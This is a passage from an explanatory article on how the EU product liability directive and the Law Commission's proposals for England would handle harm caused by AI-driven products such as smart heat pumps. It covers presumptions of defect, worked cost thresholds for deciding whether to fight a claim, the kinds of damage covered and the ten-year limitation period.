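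The most original proposal concerns proof. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) explains that, in cases of exceptional difficulty, the company would have to either accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50 per cent, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective and risk paying in full.

Suppose the family claims £10,000 and fighting the case would cost the company £3,000 that it could not recover. Paying half the claim would cost £5,000. Fighting is cheaper only if the company has more than an 80 per cent chance of winning, because at 80 per cent it expects to pay £2,000 in damages plus the £3,000 in costs, which also comes to £5,000. For a claim of £200,000 with costs of £20,000, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. In small cases, most companies would probably pay half. Families would get something without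 a long fight over a model they cannot inspect, but those with a sound claim would often receive only half of what they lost.

The proposals also leave out connected online services, such as the one that controls the heating, which the EU counts as components. The Law Commission thinks including them is unnecessary because people can sue the producer of the device. That works if the heat pump company runs the service, but is less convincing if the resident subscribed to another company's heating software. The Law Commission might reply that software is itself a product under its proposals, but many cases would then depend on whether something counts as software or as a service.

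The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government does not have to follow the report, but Northern Ireland must implement the EU directive, so people there may soon have rights that people in England lack.

People in England can also sue for negligence, but they must show that somebody was careless. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded that existing English law can adapt to harm from AI. It also thought that a developer might take on a duty of care by supplying updates. These are informed predictions until courts decide such cases.

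### What the law leaves uncovered

The EU directive counts as damage injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), the destruction or corruption of private data, and "damage to, or destruction of, any property". A stolen laptop has been neither damaged nor destroyed, so on a plain reading the family in the burglary could recover the cost of a smashed cabinet but not the value of the laptop inside it. A court might interpret the words more generously. The British proposals would cover "loss of or damage to any property", which more clearly includes theft.

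The directive covers financial loss only when it results from one of the listed kinds of damage. The executive stranded in Matthias's learning lift would therefore get no compensation either, and nor would anyone for the energy wasted when the blinds and the heat pump worked against each other. Only individuals can claim, so a housing association whose heating software runs up a large bill in 300 flats has to rely on its contract.

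A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to bring, including for some harms that product liability does not cover. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The new product directive allows, but does not require, states to set up compensation schemes for cases where nobody is liable or the liable company has gone bankrupt.

The right to compensation also runs out ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period, but ordinary updates do not. A heat pump sold in January 2027 may well still be running in 2038 on a model that the company retrained the month before. If that model causes a fire, the owner will have no claim under the directive for the heat pump, unless the retraining made the pump more dangerous and changed its original performance or purpose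 in a way the company had not foreseen.
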